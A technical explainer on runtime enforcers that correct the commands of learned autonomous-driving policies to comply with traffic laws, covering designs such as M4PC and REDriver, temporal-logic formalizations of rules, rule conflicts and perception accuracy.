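# Enforcing traffic rules at runtime on a driving system that is not retrained

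## What runtime enforcement is and where it attaches to a driving system

Runtime enforcement means running a second program, called a runtime enforcer, alongside a working system. The enforcer checks what the system is about to do against explicit rules and changes the system's output if it would break one. In automated driving, the rules are mostly traffic laws, and the system is the driving policy, the software that turns sensor data into a planned path or directly into throttle, brake and steering commands. This policy is usually a trained neural network. The enforcer acts on the policy's output and leaves the policy itself unchanged.

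A car is nearing a stop sign, and its driving policy outputs full throttle, +1 on a scale where −1 is full braking. The enforcer determines from the camera image and the speedometer that a stop sign governs the car's lane within 10 meters and that the car is still moving, so it sends the car a braking command in place of the policy's command. *Correcting Autonomous Vehicle Behavior to Ensure Rule Compliance* (Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to introduce its enforcer, M4PC (Monitoring for Property Compliance). Each rule has a precondition, which is the situation in which the rule applies, and a postcondition, which is what the vehicle's output must then satisfy. Here the precondition is a moving car and a stop sign within 10 meters. The paper is inconsistent about the postcondition, even for a rule this simple. Its walk-through corrects the command to −0.25, which is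 mild braking, but its list of rules requires −1.00 from a moving car at a stop sign.

Where an enforcer can sit depends on how the driving system is built. A modular system has separate components that pass messages to one another. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes the chain of modules in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving platform. A perception module processes the sensor readings. A planning module combines the result with the map, the destination and a forecast of what other road users and traffic lights will do, and produces a planned trajectory. The trajectory is a series of future points, each with a position, speed, acceleration and steering angle. A control module then turns the trajectory into commands.

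An end-to-end system replaces that chain with one trained network. TCP, a research system that recurs in this literature, takes a single camera image, the car's speed and the next target point on the route, and outputs steering and acceleration. Some systems fall in between. *T4PC* (Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on a training method, describes one called Interfuser. Its large network outputs ten future waypoints and the status of traffic lights and stop signs, but more than 400 lines of ordinary Python code then compute the commands.

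### Testing, monitoring and enforcing

During development, engineers test the policy in many scenarios and count its failures. This can expose a lot of bad driving but, as Toledo and colleagues point out, it cannot guarantee or even estimate how well the policy will follow a given set of rules. A runtime monitor checks the system against a rule during the drive and reports violations that have happened or are about to happen. At the stop sign, a monitor records that the car failed to stop, or warns shortly beforehand, but the car still drives through unless something acts on the warning. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) lists several kinds of monitor. Some look for unfamiliar sensor input, some compare the planned path with the predicted motion of nearby traffic, and some check written driving rules against a structured description of the scene. An enforcer is a monitor that can also change the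 system's output.

Runtime enforcement is older than learned driving. Sun and colleagues review earlier work in which one approach stopped a program as soon as it broke a security policy, and another held back the program's actions until they were known to be safe. Neither transfers easily to a car, which cannot pause in the middle of a junction while software checks its next action. Enforcers for vehicles existed before REDriver, but Sun and colleagues regard most of them as weak because they could only respond with something like emergency braking. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) applies the technique to adaptive cruise control, a conventional driver-assistance feature.

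The case for runtime enforcement on learned policies is that training cannot yet provide formal guarantees. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most public work on end-to-end driving offers better benchmark results rather than such guarantees, and that developers can add runtime constraints without giving up end-to-end learning.

### Three places to attach

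M4PC sits outside the driving system and has black-box access to it, meaning that it receives the policy's sensor data and output command but nothing from in between. Because M4PC does not have access to the policy's detections, it runs UniAD, a published driving network that locates objects in three dimensions and marks out lanes. From UniAD's output it builds a scene graph, in which objects and lanes are nodes and relations such as "controls this lane" are edges. M4PC checks its preconditions on that graph, and if the policy's command violates an active rule, it substitutes the nearest command that satisfies all active rules.

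Toledo and colleagues could apply M4PC to TCP, Interfuser and Pylot, a modular system, because it doesn't need the internals of any of them. However, it adds a second perception system, UniAD, which is slow and makes errors of its own. They list UniAD's lack of optimization for real-time use as a limitation, but cite preliminary work in which M4PC still reduced serious infractions when it checked only once a second. I would not rely on that result for the stop sign, because a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 meters in a second and could cross the whole 10-meter zone between two checks.

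A second design also acts on the final command but reads signals from inside the network as well. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, attach a "safety guard" to TFv6, an end-to-end policy that uses cameras, lidar and radar. Besides the command, the guard reads TFv6's object detections, its overhead map of the scene, the radar returns and its planned waypoints. The guard uses these signals to compute limits on throttle, brake and steering, and it moves any command that exceeds them to the nearest permitted one. It needs no perception network of its own, so it adds little computation.

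Patiño Idarraga and colleagues say the guard fits any end-to-end model "that exposes its scene signals". A network that outputs only steering and acceleration gives the guard no scene information to work with, though they argue that developers can add the missing outputs without changing the policy. That may be so, but an output that recognizes pedestrians has to be trained and connected to the network's internals, so installation would then involve training even if the driving policy stays fixed. Their experiments cover only TFv6, so the claim that the guard works across architectures rests for now on its design. The guard also relies on the policy's perception, so it can miss the same hazards. A radar check that reacts to any solid object reduces this risk, but the safety argument still assumes that perception reports the hazard.

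REDriver intercepts the planned trajectory between the planning and control modules, checks it together with the forecast of surrounding traffic, and alters it if it comes too close to breaking a traffic rule. Another check, after the control module, covers actions that appear only in the control commands, such as switching on fog lights.

Access to the plan lets the enforcer look ahead. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the plan slows the car from 7.01 to 3.89 meters per second over eight seconds while the light ahead changes from green through yellow to red. No single command looks wrong, because each one only brakes gently, but the plan puts the car 0.75 meters past the stop line, still moving, when the light is red.

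REDriver depends heavily on its host driving system, Apollo. Sun and colleagues had to write a bridge program to interpret Apollo's internal messages, and they assume that the sensor data Apollo receives is accurate. Toledo and colleagues object that the rules can refer only to things the host's perception already reports. Sun and colleagues had already argued that modular systems are similar enough for the method to carry over, naming Autoware, another open-source platform, as a second candidate. Their implementation covers two versions of Apollo.

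| Enforcer | What it reads | What it changes | Systems tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4PC | Sensor data and final command | Final command | TCP, Interfuser, Pylot |
| Safety guard | Final command, detections, overhead map, radar, planned waypoints | Final command | TFv6 |
| REDriver | Planned trajectory, traffic forecast, commands | Planned trajectory, and commands such as lights | Apollo 6.0 and 7.0 |

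Runtime enforcement can intercept a path even in a system that is not modular, as long as the policy outputs one. *AutoAgent0* (2026) applies a rule-based check to the paths proposed by an end-to-end policy and switches to a separate recovery planner when none of them passes.

### "No retraining" is not "black-box"

Descriptions of enforcers tend to conflate "no retraining" with "black-box". All three designs require no retraining, which means that the developer can install the enforcer without changing the model's weights. Only M4PC is also black-box, which means that it needs access only to the driving system's inputs and outputs.

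REDriver reads and rewrites the messages between Apollo's planning and control modules, so it needs access to the inside of the driving system. Sun and colleagues call these modules black boxes, which is right in the narrow sense that REDriver never inspects how either one computes its output. A company that buys a sealed driving unit could not install REDriver or the safety guard unless the supplier opened the relevant interfaces. Even M4PC needs a copy of the sensor feed and a place between the policy's output and the actuators, and a supplier might refuse that too.

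### Why a high-scoring policy runs a stop sign

Most tests in this field use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator whose towns contain traffic lights, pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. The policy drives in a closed loop, so each command changes what its sensors receive next. CARLA's main measure is the driving score, which is the share of the route the car completed, reduced for every infraction. Collisions and stalled routes both lower the score, so an enforcer that prevents crashes but causes delays can leave it almost unchanged, as Patiño Idarraga and colleagues found with theirs.

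TCP ranked third on the CARLA leaderboard when Toledo and colleagues chose it for their training experiments, but it still had trouble with stop signs. It learned by imitation, a method that adjusts the network until its output matches what an expert driver did in the same situation. The traffic rules themselves are not part of this training, so the network learns a rule only to the extent that the expert follows it in the demonstrations. Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) observe in *TrafficSignBench*, a benchmark for compliance with traffic signs, that such data underrepresents situations in which a specific rule matters.

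In the training data that Toledo and colleagues assembled for TCP, the car was moving with a stop sign ahead in 913 of 206,268 inputs (0.44 percent) and standing at a stop sign with a clear road in another 481 (0.23 percent). A network can do badly on all of these inputs and still match the expert closely on average.

Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, though. In the data the same group collected with Interfuser's own scripts, a red or yellow light governed the car's lane in 34.67 percent of frames. Interfuser, which presumably learned from similar data, still ran red lights. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues attribute such failures to policies that follow statistical patterns in their training data without learning the conditions that make driving safe. That explanation fits the Interfuser case, but it is broad and does not identify which pattern caused the network to fail.

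### Training for compliance instead

The obvious alternative is to put the rule into the training. T4PC (Training for Property Conformance) does this by adding a penalty for breaking rules to the usual penalty for departing from the expert. It first builds a scene graph for every training input and records which preconditions hold. If rule *i* applies and the network's output violates it, the rule's loss *L_i* is the distance from that output to the nearest permitted one. Otherwise *L_i* is zero. Suppose a stop sign requires −1 and the network outputs +0.5: the loss is 1.5. Training then minimizes the sum

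*L* = *L_expert* + Σ *λ_i L_i*

in which each weight *λ_i* starts at zero and grows after every pass through the data, in proportion to how much the network still violates rule *i*. Rules that the network keeps breaking therefore count for more and more. Where the expert's own action broke a rule, T4PC drops the imitation term for that input, so that the network does not learn the violation.

When a situation is too rare, T4PC can also create examples of it. For TCP, Toledo and colleagues took frames that met every part of a stop-sign precondition except the speed condition, and changed the recorded speed. This raised the share of inputs in which the vehicle was moving at a stop sign to 10.75 percent.

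This kind of training requires far more access to the driving system than an enforcer does. The developer needs the model's weights, and every component between the sensors and the command must be differentiable, meaning that the training procedure can calculate how a small change in each part would change the output. Ordinary program code generally isn't differentiable. To train Interfuser, Toledo and colleagues had to build a neural network to imitate the acceleration part of its Python controller, and they acknowledge that the network's inaccuracies may have disturbed the training. The later M4PC paper rules the method out for a modular system like Pylot. T4PC also took its scene graphs from the simulator's ground truth, the exact state of the scene, which a real car does not have.

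The training also does not carry over reliably to places the network has not seen. After Toledo and colleagues trained a network on the red-and-yellow-light rule alone, 854 of 4,198 violations of that rule remained in towns held out of training. Smirnova and colleagues instead fine-tuned a planner on trajectories that kept the rules. This raised the share of test scenarios it finished without breaking the rule in question from 5.9 to 72.3 percent, but it still failed in more than a quarter of them.

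Training has the advantage that its extra computation happens before the car sets out. In the T4PC experiments, one rule raised the median time to process a batch of training images from 232 to 612 milliseconds, further rules added almost nothing, and the finished network needs no additional program on the road. An enforcer has to run on every drive. REDriver adds little computation, taking on average under 2.5 milliseconds per check, while M4PC has to run an entire perception network. An enforcer can also interfere when nothing is wrong. On familiar routes, the safety guard lowered TFv6's driving score from 90.2 to 86.7.

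Toledo and colleagues, who built both T4PC and M4PC, recommend using the two approaches together because a policy that breaks fewer rules leaves fewer commands to correct. They have not yet tested the combination.

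## Turning a traffic law into a rule a machine can check

Traffic law is written for people, but an enforcer can act only on what it can measure or detect, such as speed, the distance to a line or the color of a light. Someone therefore has to rewrite each law as a test that uses only such information. The four steps are to choose an article of the law, separate when it applies from what it requires, list its exceptions, and supply numbers where the law gives none.

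Only part of a traffic code can be turned into rules a machine can check. In *SD4AS*, the dissertation that includes M4PC, Toledo (2025) reviewed 207 numbered sections of the Virginia driving code and set aside 93 as irrelevant to an automated vehicle, such as the ban on driving more than thirteen hours in any twenty-four. His formal language could express 87 of the remaining 114 in full and 8 in part. The 87 sections make up 76 percent of the applicable sections but only 42 percent of all 207. Of the 19 it could not express, 4 are too vague, including the section on reckless driving, and 15 require the software to follow a particular road user over time. M4PC takes four of its six rules from the sections on stop signs and traffic lights, which are among the 8 that the language could express only in part.

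### The red-light article as a formula

Article 38(3) of China's road traffic regulations prohibits vehicles from passing a red light unless they are turning right and do not hinder other vehicles or pedestrians. For REDriver, Sun and colleagues translated this law into the rule language of LawBreaker, an earlier tool for testing driving systems against traffic laws. The language has 17 variables and 16 functions, which describe things like the car's speed, its distance to a stop line, and whether a pedestrian with priority is nearby. It can express the traffic laws of China and Singapore.

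With distances in meters, speeds in meters per second and times in seconds, the main part of the article becomes:

□ ( *light* = red ∧ (*D*(stop line) < 2 ∨ *D*(junction) < 2) ∧ *direction* ≠ right → ◇[0,3] *speed* < 0.5 )

The symbols ∧, ∨ and → mean "and", "or" and "if … then". The square means "always", so the statement in the brackets must hold at every moment. The diamond means "eventually", here within the next three seconds. The part before the arrow is the precondition, which holds when the light is red, the car is within 2 meters of the stop line or junction, and the car is not turning right. The part after the arrow is the postcondition, which requires the speed to drop below 0.5 within three seconds.

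A companion formula covers right turns:

□ ( *light* = red ∧ (*D*(stop line) < 2 ∨ *D*(junction) < 2) ∧ *direction* = right ∧ no vehicle or pedestrian with priority within 20 → ◇[0,2] *speed* > 0.5 )

Because the article is vague, Sun and colleagues added all of these numbers themselves, as adjustable constants. Traffic rules are often imprecise because courts have to decide cases on incomplete evidence. A car records its own speed and position, so it can apply a more precise rule than a court could. A developer should still check how courts have read the article before choosing the constants.

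The formulas also differ from the article in ways unrelated to vagueness. The article prohibits passing the light, while the formula only requires the car to slow down soon after it comes near the line. Suppose a car enters the 2-meter zone at 5 meters per second and brakes evenly to a stop in 2.5 seconds. It travels 6.25 meters and stops in the junction, 4.25 meters past the line, while the light is red. The car still complies with the formula because its speed fell below 0.5 in time.

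The article permits a car to turn right on red, but the right-turn formula requires it to be moving within two seconds if the way is clear. If a pedestrian with priority is in the way, neither formula applies, because one excludes right turns and the other requires a clear road. The two formulas therefore omit the article's condition that the car must not hinder anyone, though another rule in the set may restore it.

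A third operator, "until", written U, comes closer to the prohibition:

□ ( *light* = red ∧ *D*(stop line) > 0 ∧ *direction* ≠ right → ( *D*(stop line) > 0 U *light* ≠ red ) )

A car that has not crossed the stop line when the light is red must now stay behind it until the light changes. This version still needs two repairs. First, a car traveling at 50 km/h one meter from the line when the light turns red cannot stop in time, so the rule has to take effect during the yellow phase. Second, the standard "until" requires the light to change before the record ends. An eight-second plan that ends with the car waiting at a red light would therefore fail, so the rule needs an added "or the light stays red to the end".

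"Always", "eventually" and "until" come from linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing sequences of steps, where each basic statement is true or false at each step. Signal temporal logic (STL), which REDriver uses, applies the same operators to measured quantities and adds time limits such as [0,3].

### Robustness: how close a rule is to being broken

STL can also give a number instead of a yes or no. This number, called the robustness, is positive when a trajectory follows the rule, and its size is the margin. REDriver treats a robustness of zero or below as a violation.

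For a simple comparison such as *speed* < 0.5, the robustness is 0.5 minus the speed. "Not" reverses the sign. "And" takes the minimum of its parts, since all of them must hold, and "or" takes the maximum. "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum over its time window. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its robustness is the larger of B's robustness and the negative of A's.

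For example, a car that slows over three seconds has to drop below 0.5 meters per second at some point and stay below 3.5 meters per second throughout.

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | 0.5 − speed | 3.5 − speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.8 | −1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3.2 |

The robustness of "eventually below 0.5" is the largest value in the third column, 0.2. The robustness of "always below 3.5" is the smallest value in the last column, 0.5. The robustness of both requirements together is the smaller of the two, 0.2, so the car complies with 0.2 meters per second to spare. If its final speed had been 0.6 meters per second, the result would have been −0.1, a violation.

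"Until" combines the two operations. Each moment at which the second statement might come true is given a value, which is the smaller of the second statement's robustness at that moment and the first statement's lowest robustness up to then. The robustness of "until" is the largest of these values.

In the earlier red-light example from Sun and colleagues, the planned path crosses the line on red. For most of the approach, the robustness is the car's distance to the zone where the rule starts to apply, 2 meters before the line. The car starts 44 meters from the line, so the precondition is false by 42 meters and the robustness is 42. It falls to 28.66, 17.17 and 6.15 as the check covers more of the plan, and reaches 0 when the plan puts the car over the line.

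The final value is 0 even though the car is still moving at 3.89 meters per second, which is 3.39 too fast. The cause is the equality *light* = red. The robustness of an equality is minus the difference between its two sides, so it can never exceed zero, and "if … then" takes the larger of zero and −3.39. A car running the light at 20 meters per second would also get 0, so we can tell from the value that the car broke this rule but not how badly. A postcondition should never be an equality for the same reason, because even a parked car would count as violating "*speed* = 0".

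The minimum and maximum also compare meters with meters per second and with arbitrary codes. REDriver represents green as 1, yellow as 0 and red as 2. When a car is one meter from the line and not slowing down, the red-light rule at that instant has a robustness of 1 on green and 2 on yellow, as if green were closer to red than yellow is. To compare margins across rules, a developer has to scale each quantity first. Colors are better treated as true-or-false conditions.

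### Six rules from Virginia

M4PC does without time and robustness. Each of its rules describes a single moment and sets a permitted range of acceleration, from −1 (full braking) to +1 (full throttle). Toledo and colleagues give these six, each with the section of the Virginia code it comes from:

| Rule | Section | The rule applies when | Permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.2-816 | Something is within 10 m ahead in the car's lane | −1 to −0.25 |
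| 2 | 46.2-833 | The lane's light is red or yellow | −1 to −0.25 |
| 3 | 46.2-888 | Nothing is within 25 m ahead in the lane, and there is no red or yellow light and no stop sign | 0.25 to 1 |
| 4 | 46.2-833 | The light is green and nothing is within 10 m ahead in the lane | 0.25 to 1 |
| 5 | 46.2-821 | The car is moving at 0.1 m/s or more, with a stop sign within 10 m | −1 |
| 6 | 46.2-821 | The car is slower than 0.1 m/s, with a stop sign within 10 m and nothing within 7 m ahead in the lane | 0.75 |

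These rules are easy to check, but they differ a lot from the statutes. Section 46.2-816 forbids a driver to follow another vehicle "more closely than is reasonable and prudent". Rule 1 replaces that judgment with a minimum gap of 10 meters at any speed. At 50 km/h the car covers 10 meters in 0.7 seconds, which is a short following distance, while in a stationary queue the rule stops the car from closing up behind the one in front. Elsewhere in his dissertation, Toledo derives a different rule from the same section, which forbids the car to be within 4 meters of the vehicle ahead while traveling above a set speed. A claim that an enforcer "implements section 816" therefore means little without the formula it uses.

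Rule 3 departs further from its source. Under Toledo's other version of section 46.2-888, a moving car with a clear lane should not stop, but under M4PC's version it should accelerate. On an empty road, the rule requires a throttle of at least 0.25 however fast the car is already going. M4PC has no speed limit rule, and Toledo and colleagues warn that it prioritizes the rules it has over any left out.

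Some constants come from the software instead of the law. The 0.1 threshold for "stopped" comes from CARLA's low-level controller. A car creeping at 0.3 meters per second is therefore still moving under M4PC's rules, though it is slow enough to satisfy REDriver's red-light formula. The 0.75 in rule 6 seems to have a similar origin. In the T4PC experiments, Toledo and colleagues required an acceleration of at least 0.75 after a stop, which was the highest that TCP and Interfuser could output, so the rule amounted to requiring full throttle.

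### A stop sign needs memory

Rules 5 and 6 concern the same stop sign. A moving car near the sign must brake fully, and a stopped car near the sign must accelerate if the lane ahead is clear. Neither rule records whether the car has already made its stop.

Suppose a car comes within 10 meters of the sign at 5 meters per second. Rule 5 requires full braking. At a hard deceleration of 8 meters per second squared, the car stops after about 1.6 meters, 8.4 meters short of the sign. Rule 6 then requires acceleration, but once the car reaches 0.1 meters per second, rule 5 requires full braking again. If the throttle produces 3 meters per second squared and M4PC checks 20 times a second, the car moves about 5 millimeters every tenth of a second and takes nearly three minutes to reach the sign.

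That calculation assumes the car responds instantly to every command, and its result did not occur in simulation, where TCP with M4PC and accurate scene graphs was blocked only 0.08 times per route on average. Something must therefore release the car. Perhaps the scene graph stops linking the sign to the lane, or the car rolls far enough between checks. The M4PC paper describes no step that cancels the sign after a stop, so anyone reusing these two rules should find out what ends the cycle in their own system.

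The two rules come from T4PC, in which Toledo and colleagues acknowledge that they only approximate "stop before continuing". A rule that looks at a single moment cannot fully express this requirement, because the right command depends on whether the car has already stopped. The approximation did less harm in T4PC, where it only influenced what a network learned, than it does in an enforcer, where it overrides the driving command.

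LTL can state the requirement properly. Toledo writes the stop-sign rule for his runtime monitor roughly as follows:

□ ( no sign now ∧ sign at the next step → from the next step: ( sign U ( stopped ∨ □ sign ) ) )

The formula requires that once a stop sign begins to apply to the car's lane, it continues to apply until the car has stopped. If the sign no longer applies and the car hasn't yet stopped, the car has driven past it. The last part of the formula, "□ sign", covers a drive that ends while the car is still approaching the sign. Toledo notes that the formula accepts a stop well before the line and does not require separate stops at two successive signs in one lane.

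Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), from Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich, use a stricter rule that requires the vehicle to stop before the marked line and stay there for a specified time. The rule is part of an enforcer that repairs planned trajectories, and they applied it in real-world driving.

A formula of this kind still does not give the enforcer a command. The monitor detects the violation when the sign stops applying, and by then the car has passed it. Toledo leaves translating a monitor's state into limits on the command for future work, and M4PC accepts only single-moment rules. But a small state machine is enough for a stop sign. The numbers below are examples, and a developer would have to set the actual values for the local law and the vehicle.

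| State | Permitted command | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching | Anything that still lets the car stop before the line | The car is slower than 0.1 m/s and within 2 m of the line: go to Stopped |
| Stopped | Brake held | One second has passed: go to Yielding |
| Yielding | Brake held | Nobody with priority is in or near the junction: go to Released |
| Released | No limit from this sign | The car has passed the sign: delete the record |

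The Released state ends the cycle of braking and accelerating. The enforcer has recorded the stop, so the car may move again with the sign still in view. If another vehicle with priority appears before the car enters the junction, the machine returns to Yielding. Other rules, such as those on traffic ahead, still apply in every state.

Each stop sign needs its own record, so that a second sign requires a second stop. The enforcer also has to recognize when it is still seeing the same sign. If the detector loses the sign for an instant and then reports it as new, the enforcer starts over and stops a car that is already pulling away. Storing the sign's position on a map is one way to guard against this.

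An all-way stop requires even more memory. The first car to arrive goes first, so the Yielding state must keep track of which vehicles were already there. Toledo's language cannot track individual vehicles this way, which is the limitation behind the 15 sections of the Virginia code mentioned earlier.

### When two rules leave no permitted command

M4PC can correct a command only if some command satisfies every active rule. Toledo and colleagues therefore require the rules to be consistent, meaning that whenever the preconditions of two rules hold together, at least one command must satisfy both postconditions. Checking pairs is enough for M4PC because its postconditions are ranges, and if every two ranges in a set overlap, they all share at least one value. With more complicated postconditions, three rules can be impossible to satisfy together even if any two of them are compatible.

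M4PC relies on the developer to certify that the rules are consistent, but the rules used on Pylot (1, 2, 4, 5 and 6) are inconsistent as written. Rule 4 requires an acceleration of at least 0.25 at a green light with a clear lane, while rule 5 requires an acceleration of −1 from a moving car near a stop sign. If a lane has both a green light and a stop sign, no command satisfies both rules. Such lanes should be rare, but a detector that assigns a side street's stop sign to the wrong lane would cause the same conflict. Adding the condition "no stop sign governs the lane" to rule 4, as in rule 3, would fix this.

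A clash between rules 1 and 6 should be much more common. Suppose a car has stopped at a stop sign and the car in front pulls away. Rule 6 requires 0.75 once the gap exceeds 7 meters, but rule 1 requires −0.25 or lower until the gap exceeds 10 meters, so the allowed set is empty between those distances. Using the same distance in both rules would remove the problem. Rule 6 also conflicts with rule 2 if a stopped car faces both a stop sign and a red light.

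The paper gives no procedure for an empty set because it assumes one cannot occur. An implementation could crash, pass on the policy's original command or apply whichever rule it evaluated last, so a buyer should ask which it does.

T4PC checks for conflicting rules automatically. It searches its training data for moments when the preconditions of two rules both hold, then uses a solver to test whether their postconditions are compatible. This took less than 0.01 seconds for its eight rules, but it finds only the conflicts that occur in the data. Toledo and colleagues argue that this is acceptable for training, which uses only the dataset. Their argument does not apply to an enforcer, which has to handle new scenes on every drive. With six rules, a developer can check all 15 pairs by hand for conflicts that could arise on the road.

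### Ranking rules and writing in exceptions

Traffic rules can conflict even when they are drafted correctly. Aptiv's *Structured AI and Rulebooks*, a page from a supplier of driving technology, gives two examples in which one rule has to take priority over another: a car with a green light has to stop for a jaywalking pedestrian, and a double-parked truck may force a car across a solid lane marking.

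One way to resolve conflicts between rules is to rank them. The enforcer starts with the full range of commands and applies the rules in order of importance, narrowing the range each time. If a rule would leave no commands, the enforcer skips it and records the skip. When collision rules come first, then rules about lights and signs, and rules about making progress come last, all three conflicts on Pylot end in braking.

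Weighting the rules is less suitable than ranking them strictly, because a weighted compromise can break both rules when a strict ranking would keep one. Suppose the enforcer picks the command with the smallest weighted total of squared distances from what each rule requires. If a green light requires 0.25, a stop sign requires −1, and the two have equal weights, the enforcer picks −0.375. The car then brakes lightly, which satisfies neither rule.

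The three conflicts on Pylot also share a source, which is that one rule requires braking while another requires acceleration. Like the Chinese right-turn formula, the acceleration rules require what the law only permits. A green light permits a driver to go when the way is clear. If rules 4 and 6 allowed acceleration instead of requiring it, they could never contradict a braking rule. But the enforcer could then no longer make a hesitant policy move the car, and a car that stands at a green light for no reason is also a problem.

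A fixed ranking handles the jaywalking pedestrian but not the double-parked truck. If lane markings always outrank progress, the car waits behind the truck indefinitely. If progress always outranks lane markings, the car can cross a solid line to pass a slow cyclist. The truck case requires a conditional exception that lets the car cross the line if the obstruction has not moved for some time and the oncoming lane is clear for the whole maneuver. This exception adds more constants to set and more things to detect.

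Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, include such cases in the formalization itself because, they argue, safe driving sometimes requires breaking a rule. An exception written into the law is different from a breach that the circumstances might excuse. A right turn on red is lawful under the Chinese article, but edging past a red light to make room for an ambulance may not be, depending on the jurisdiction. A developer can write a lawful exception into the precondition, but the company's lawyers and the regulator should also help decide whether to program an excusable breach.

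A police officer directing traffic creates a lawful exception to the red-light rule, since the officer's signals generally take precedence over the lights. The rule then needs the extra condition "and no officer is directing this lane", and a separate, higher-ranked rule has to require the car to follow the officer's signal. Both rules depend on detecting the officer and reading the gesture correctly. An enforcer that misses an officer waving traffic through will hold the car at a red light and block the junction, but it is far more dangerous to mistake a pedestrian's wave for an officer's signal and switch off the red-light rule while cross traffic is moving. The enforcer should therefore require much stronger evidence for an exception that lets the car go than for one that makes it stop.

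## Detecting which rule applies from sensor data

Most of what an enforcer has to detect is easier to recognize than an officer's gesture. But even at an ordinary traffic light, the enforcer must determine both whether the light is red and whether it governs the car's lane. If it gets the color right but the lane wrong, it may stop the car for a red arrow meant for another lane, or let the car run a red light because the next lane has a green one.

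### From camera images to a scene graph

M4PC builds its scene graph in two steps. First, UniAD turns images from several cameras into three-dimensional boxes around objects and a set of lane areas. RelExtract then places the boxes and lanes on a bird's-eye view, a flat plan of the scene from above. The plan gives every object a position in meters, whereas in a camera image a small sign nearby can look the same as a large one far away.

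RelExtract then adds the edges, linking vehicles and pedestrians to the lanes they occupy, and signs and lights to the lanes they regulate. It also records whether each object is in front of, behind or beside the car, and how far away it is. Toledo and colleagues wrote their own generator because earlier ones handled lanes badly. RoadScene2Vec treats every road as having three lanes, and DriST, which uses vision-language models, does not detect lanes.

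M4PC tests a precondition by following the edges. For the red-light rule, it starts at the car's node, finds any traffic light that controls the car, and checks whether that light is red or yellow. For the rule about traffic ahead, it collects the objects within 10 meters, the objects in the car's lane and the objects in front of the car. The rule applies if at least one object is in all three sets, so a nearby car parked ahead but outside the lane does not trigger it.

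One wrong entry in the graph can switch a rule on or off. For example, if UniAD places a stop sign at 12 meters when it is really at 9, the system does not yet apply the stop-sign rule. Toledo and colleagues report that UniAD has difficulty with distant traffic lights and with objects very close to the car. They do not explain how RelExtract determines which lane a light regulates, which anyone reusing the method would need to know.

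### How accurately detectors read lights and signs

Once a detector has found a traffic light, telling red from green is fairly easy. *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving scenes, uses a simple classifier that sorts a light's bright pixels by hue. The classifier agreed with human labels on 97.81 percent of 11,318 lights. On a subset of 5,300 lights, it recognized 99.35 percent of the reds and 99.38 percent of the greens.

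Yellow caused most of the errors, perhaps partly because the classifier's hue ranges for red and yellow overlap. These errors matter because an enforcer has to start braking during the yellow phase. The test also used pre-marked outlines of the lights, so it does not count lights that a detector would have missed.

In *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition*, Schmidt, Abdul Nazar and colleagues (2025) trained versions of YOLO11, a standard object detector, to find traffic lights and signs in the CARLA simulator. The versions they chose reached an F1 score of 0.999 on both tasks. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found, and its maximum is 1. However, they fine-tuned and validated the light detector on only 588 simulator images, which had labels for red and green but not yellow.

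*Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on real signs from around the world, in 454 categories. The best model in the main comparison, a version of the image-and-text model CLIP, classified 95.3 percent correctly. Its accuracy fell to 93.1 percent on images smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, which is how a distant sign appears, and to 92.9 percent on the rarest categories. ResNet50, a common older network that needs about a tenth of the computation, dropped much further on the rarest signs, from 92.6 to 83.8 percent.

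CLIP averaged 93.5 percent accuracy when the researchers tested it on signs from a region, or from one worldwide dataset, that they had left out of the training data. All of these tests used images already cropped to the sign. An enforcer must also find the sign in the full scene, so its overall error rate will be higher. But it may need only a few categories, and a stop sign is easier to recognize than most signs.

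### Which light governs the car

Matching lights to lanes is much less reliable than reading a light's color. *One Perception, All Maneuvers* (Zou, Zheng et al., 2026) presents a benchmark built from images taken near intersections with traffic lights. For each image, a model must decide whether the lights permit the car to go straight, turn left, turn right or make a U-turn. The false-go rate is the share of forbidden maneuvers that the model marks as permitted, and the false-stop rate is the share of permitted maneuvers that it marks as forbidden.

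Zou and colleagues trained a model to make this decision directly from the image. They compared it with TLD-READY, which relies on the arrow symbols in the lights, and with TopoPoint and One-Stage, which first predict the lane layout and then link lights to lanes. They also tested general-purpose multimodal models, including Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, which had no training for this task.

| Method | False-go | False-stop |
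|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues' model | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| TLD-READY | 30.2% | 1.2% |
| TopoPoint | 52.3% | 1.0% |
| One-Stage | 57.2% | 1.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 1.3% | 48.8% |

Nemotron has the lowest false-go rate only because it forbids almost half of the permitted maneuvers. The two methods that predict lanes miss more than half of the prohibitions. These results are a reason for caution about M4PC, which also links lights to lanes that it detects from camera images, although Zou and colleagues did not test RelExtract.

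TopoPoint's go-or-stop decisions are 86.8 percent correct, even though it misses most prohibitions. The published error rates imply that the correct answer is "stop" only about 24 percent of the time, so a model that always answered "go" would be right about 76 percent of the time. Because a single accuracy figure can hide missed prohibitions, a buyer should ask for the false-go rate.

These figures don't measure how often a car would run red lights, because each test uses a single image, while a car sees the light repeatedly as it approaches, and the benchmark scores all four maneuvers, although the car will make only one. The benchmark also treats a maneuver as permitted when the annotators could not match a light to it. An enforcer should not do the same, because failing to find a light does not establish that there is none.

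### Feeding detections to a language-model driver

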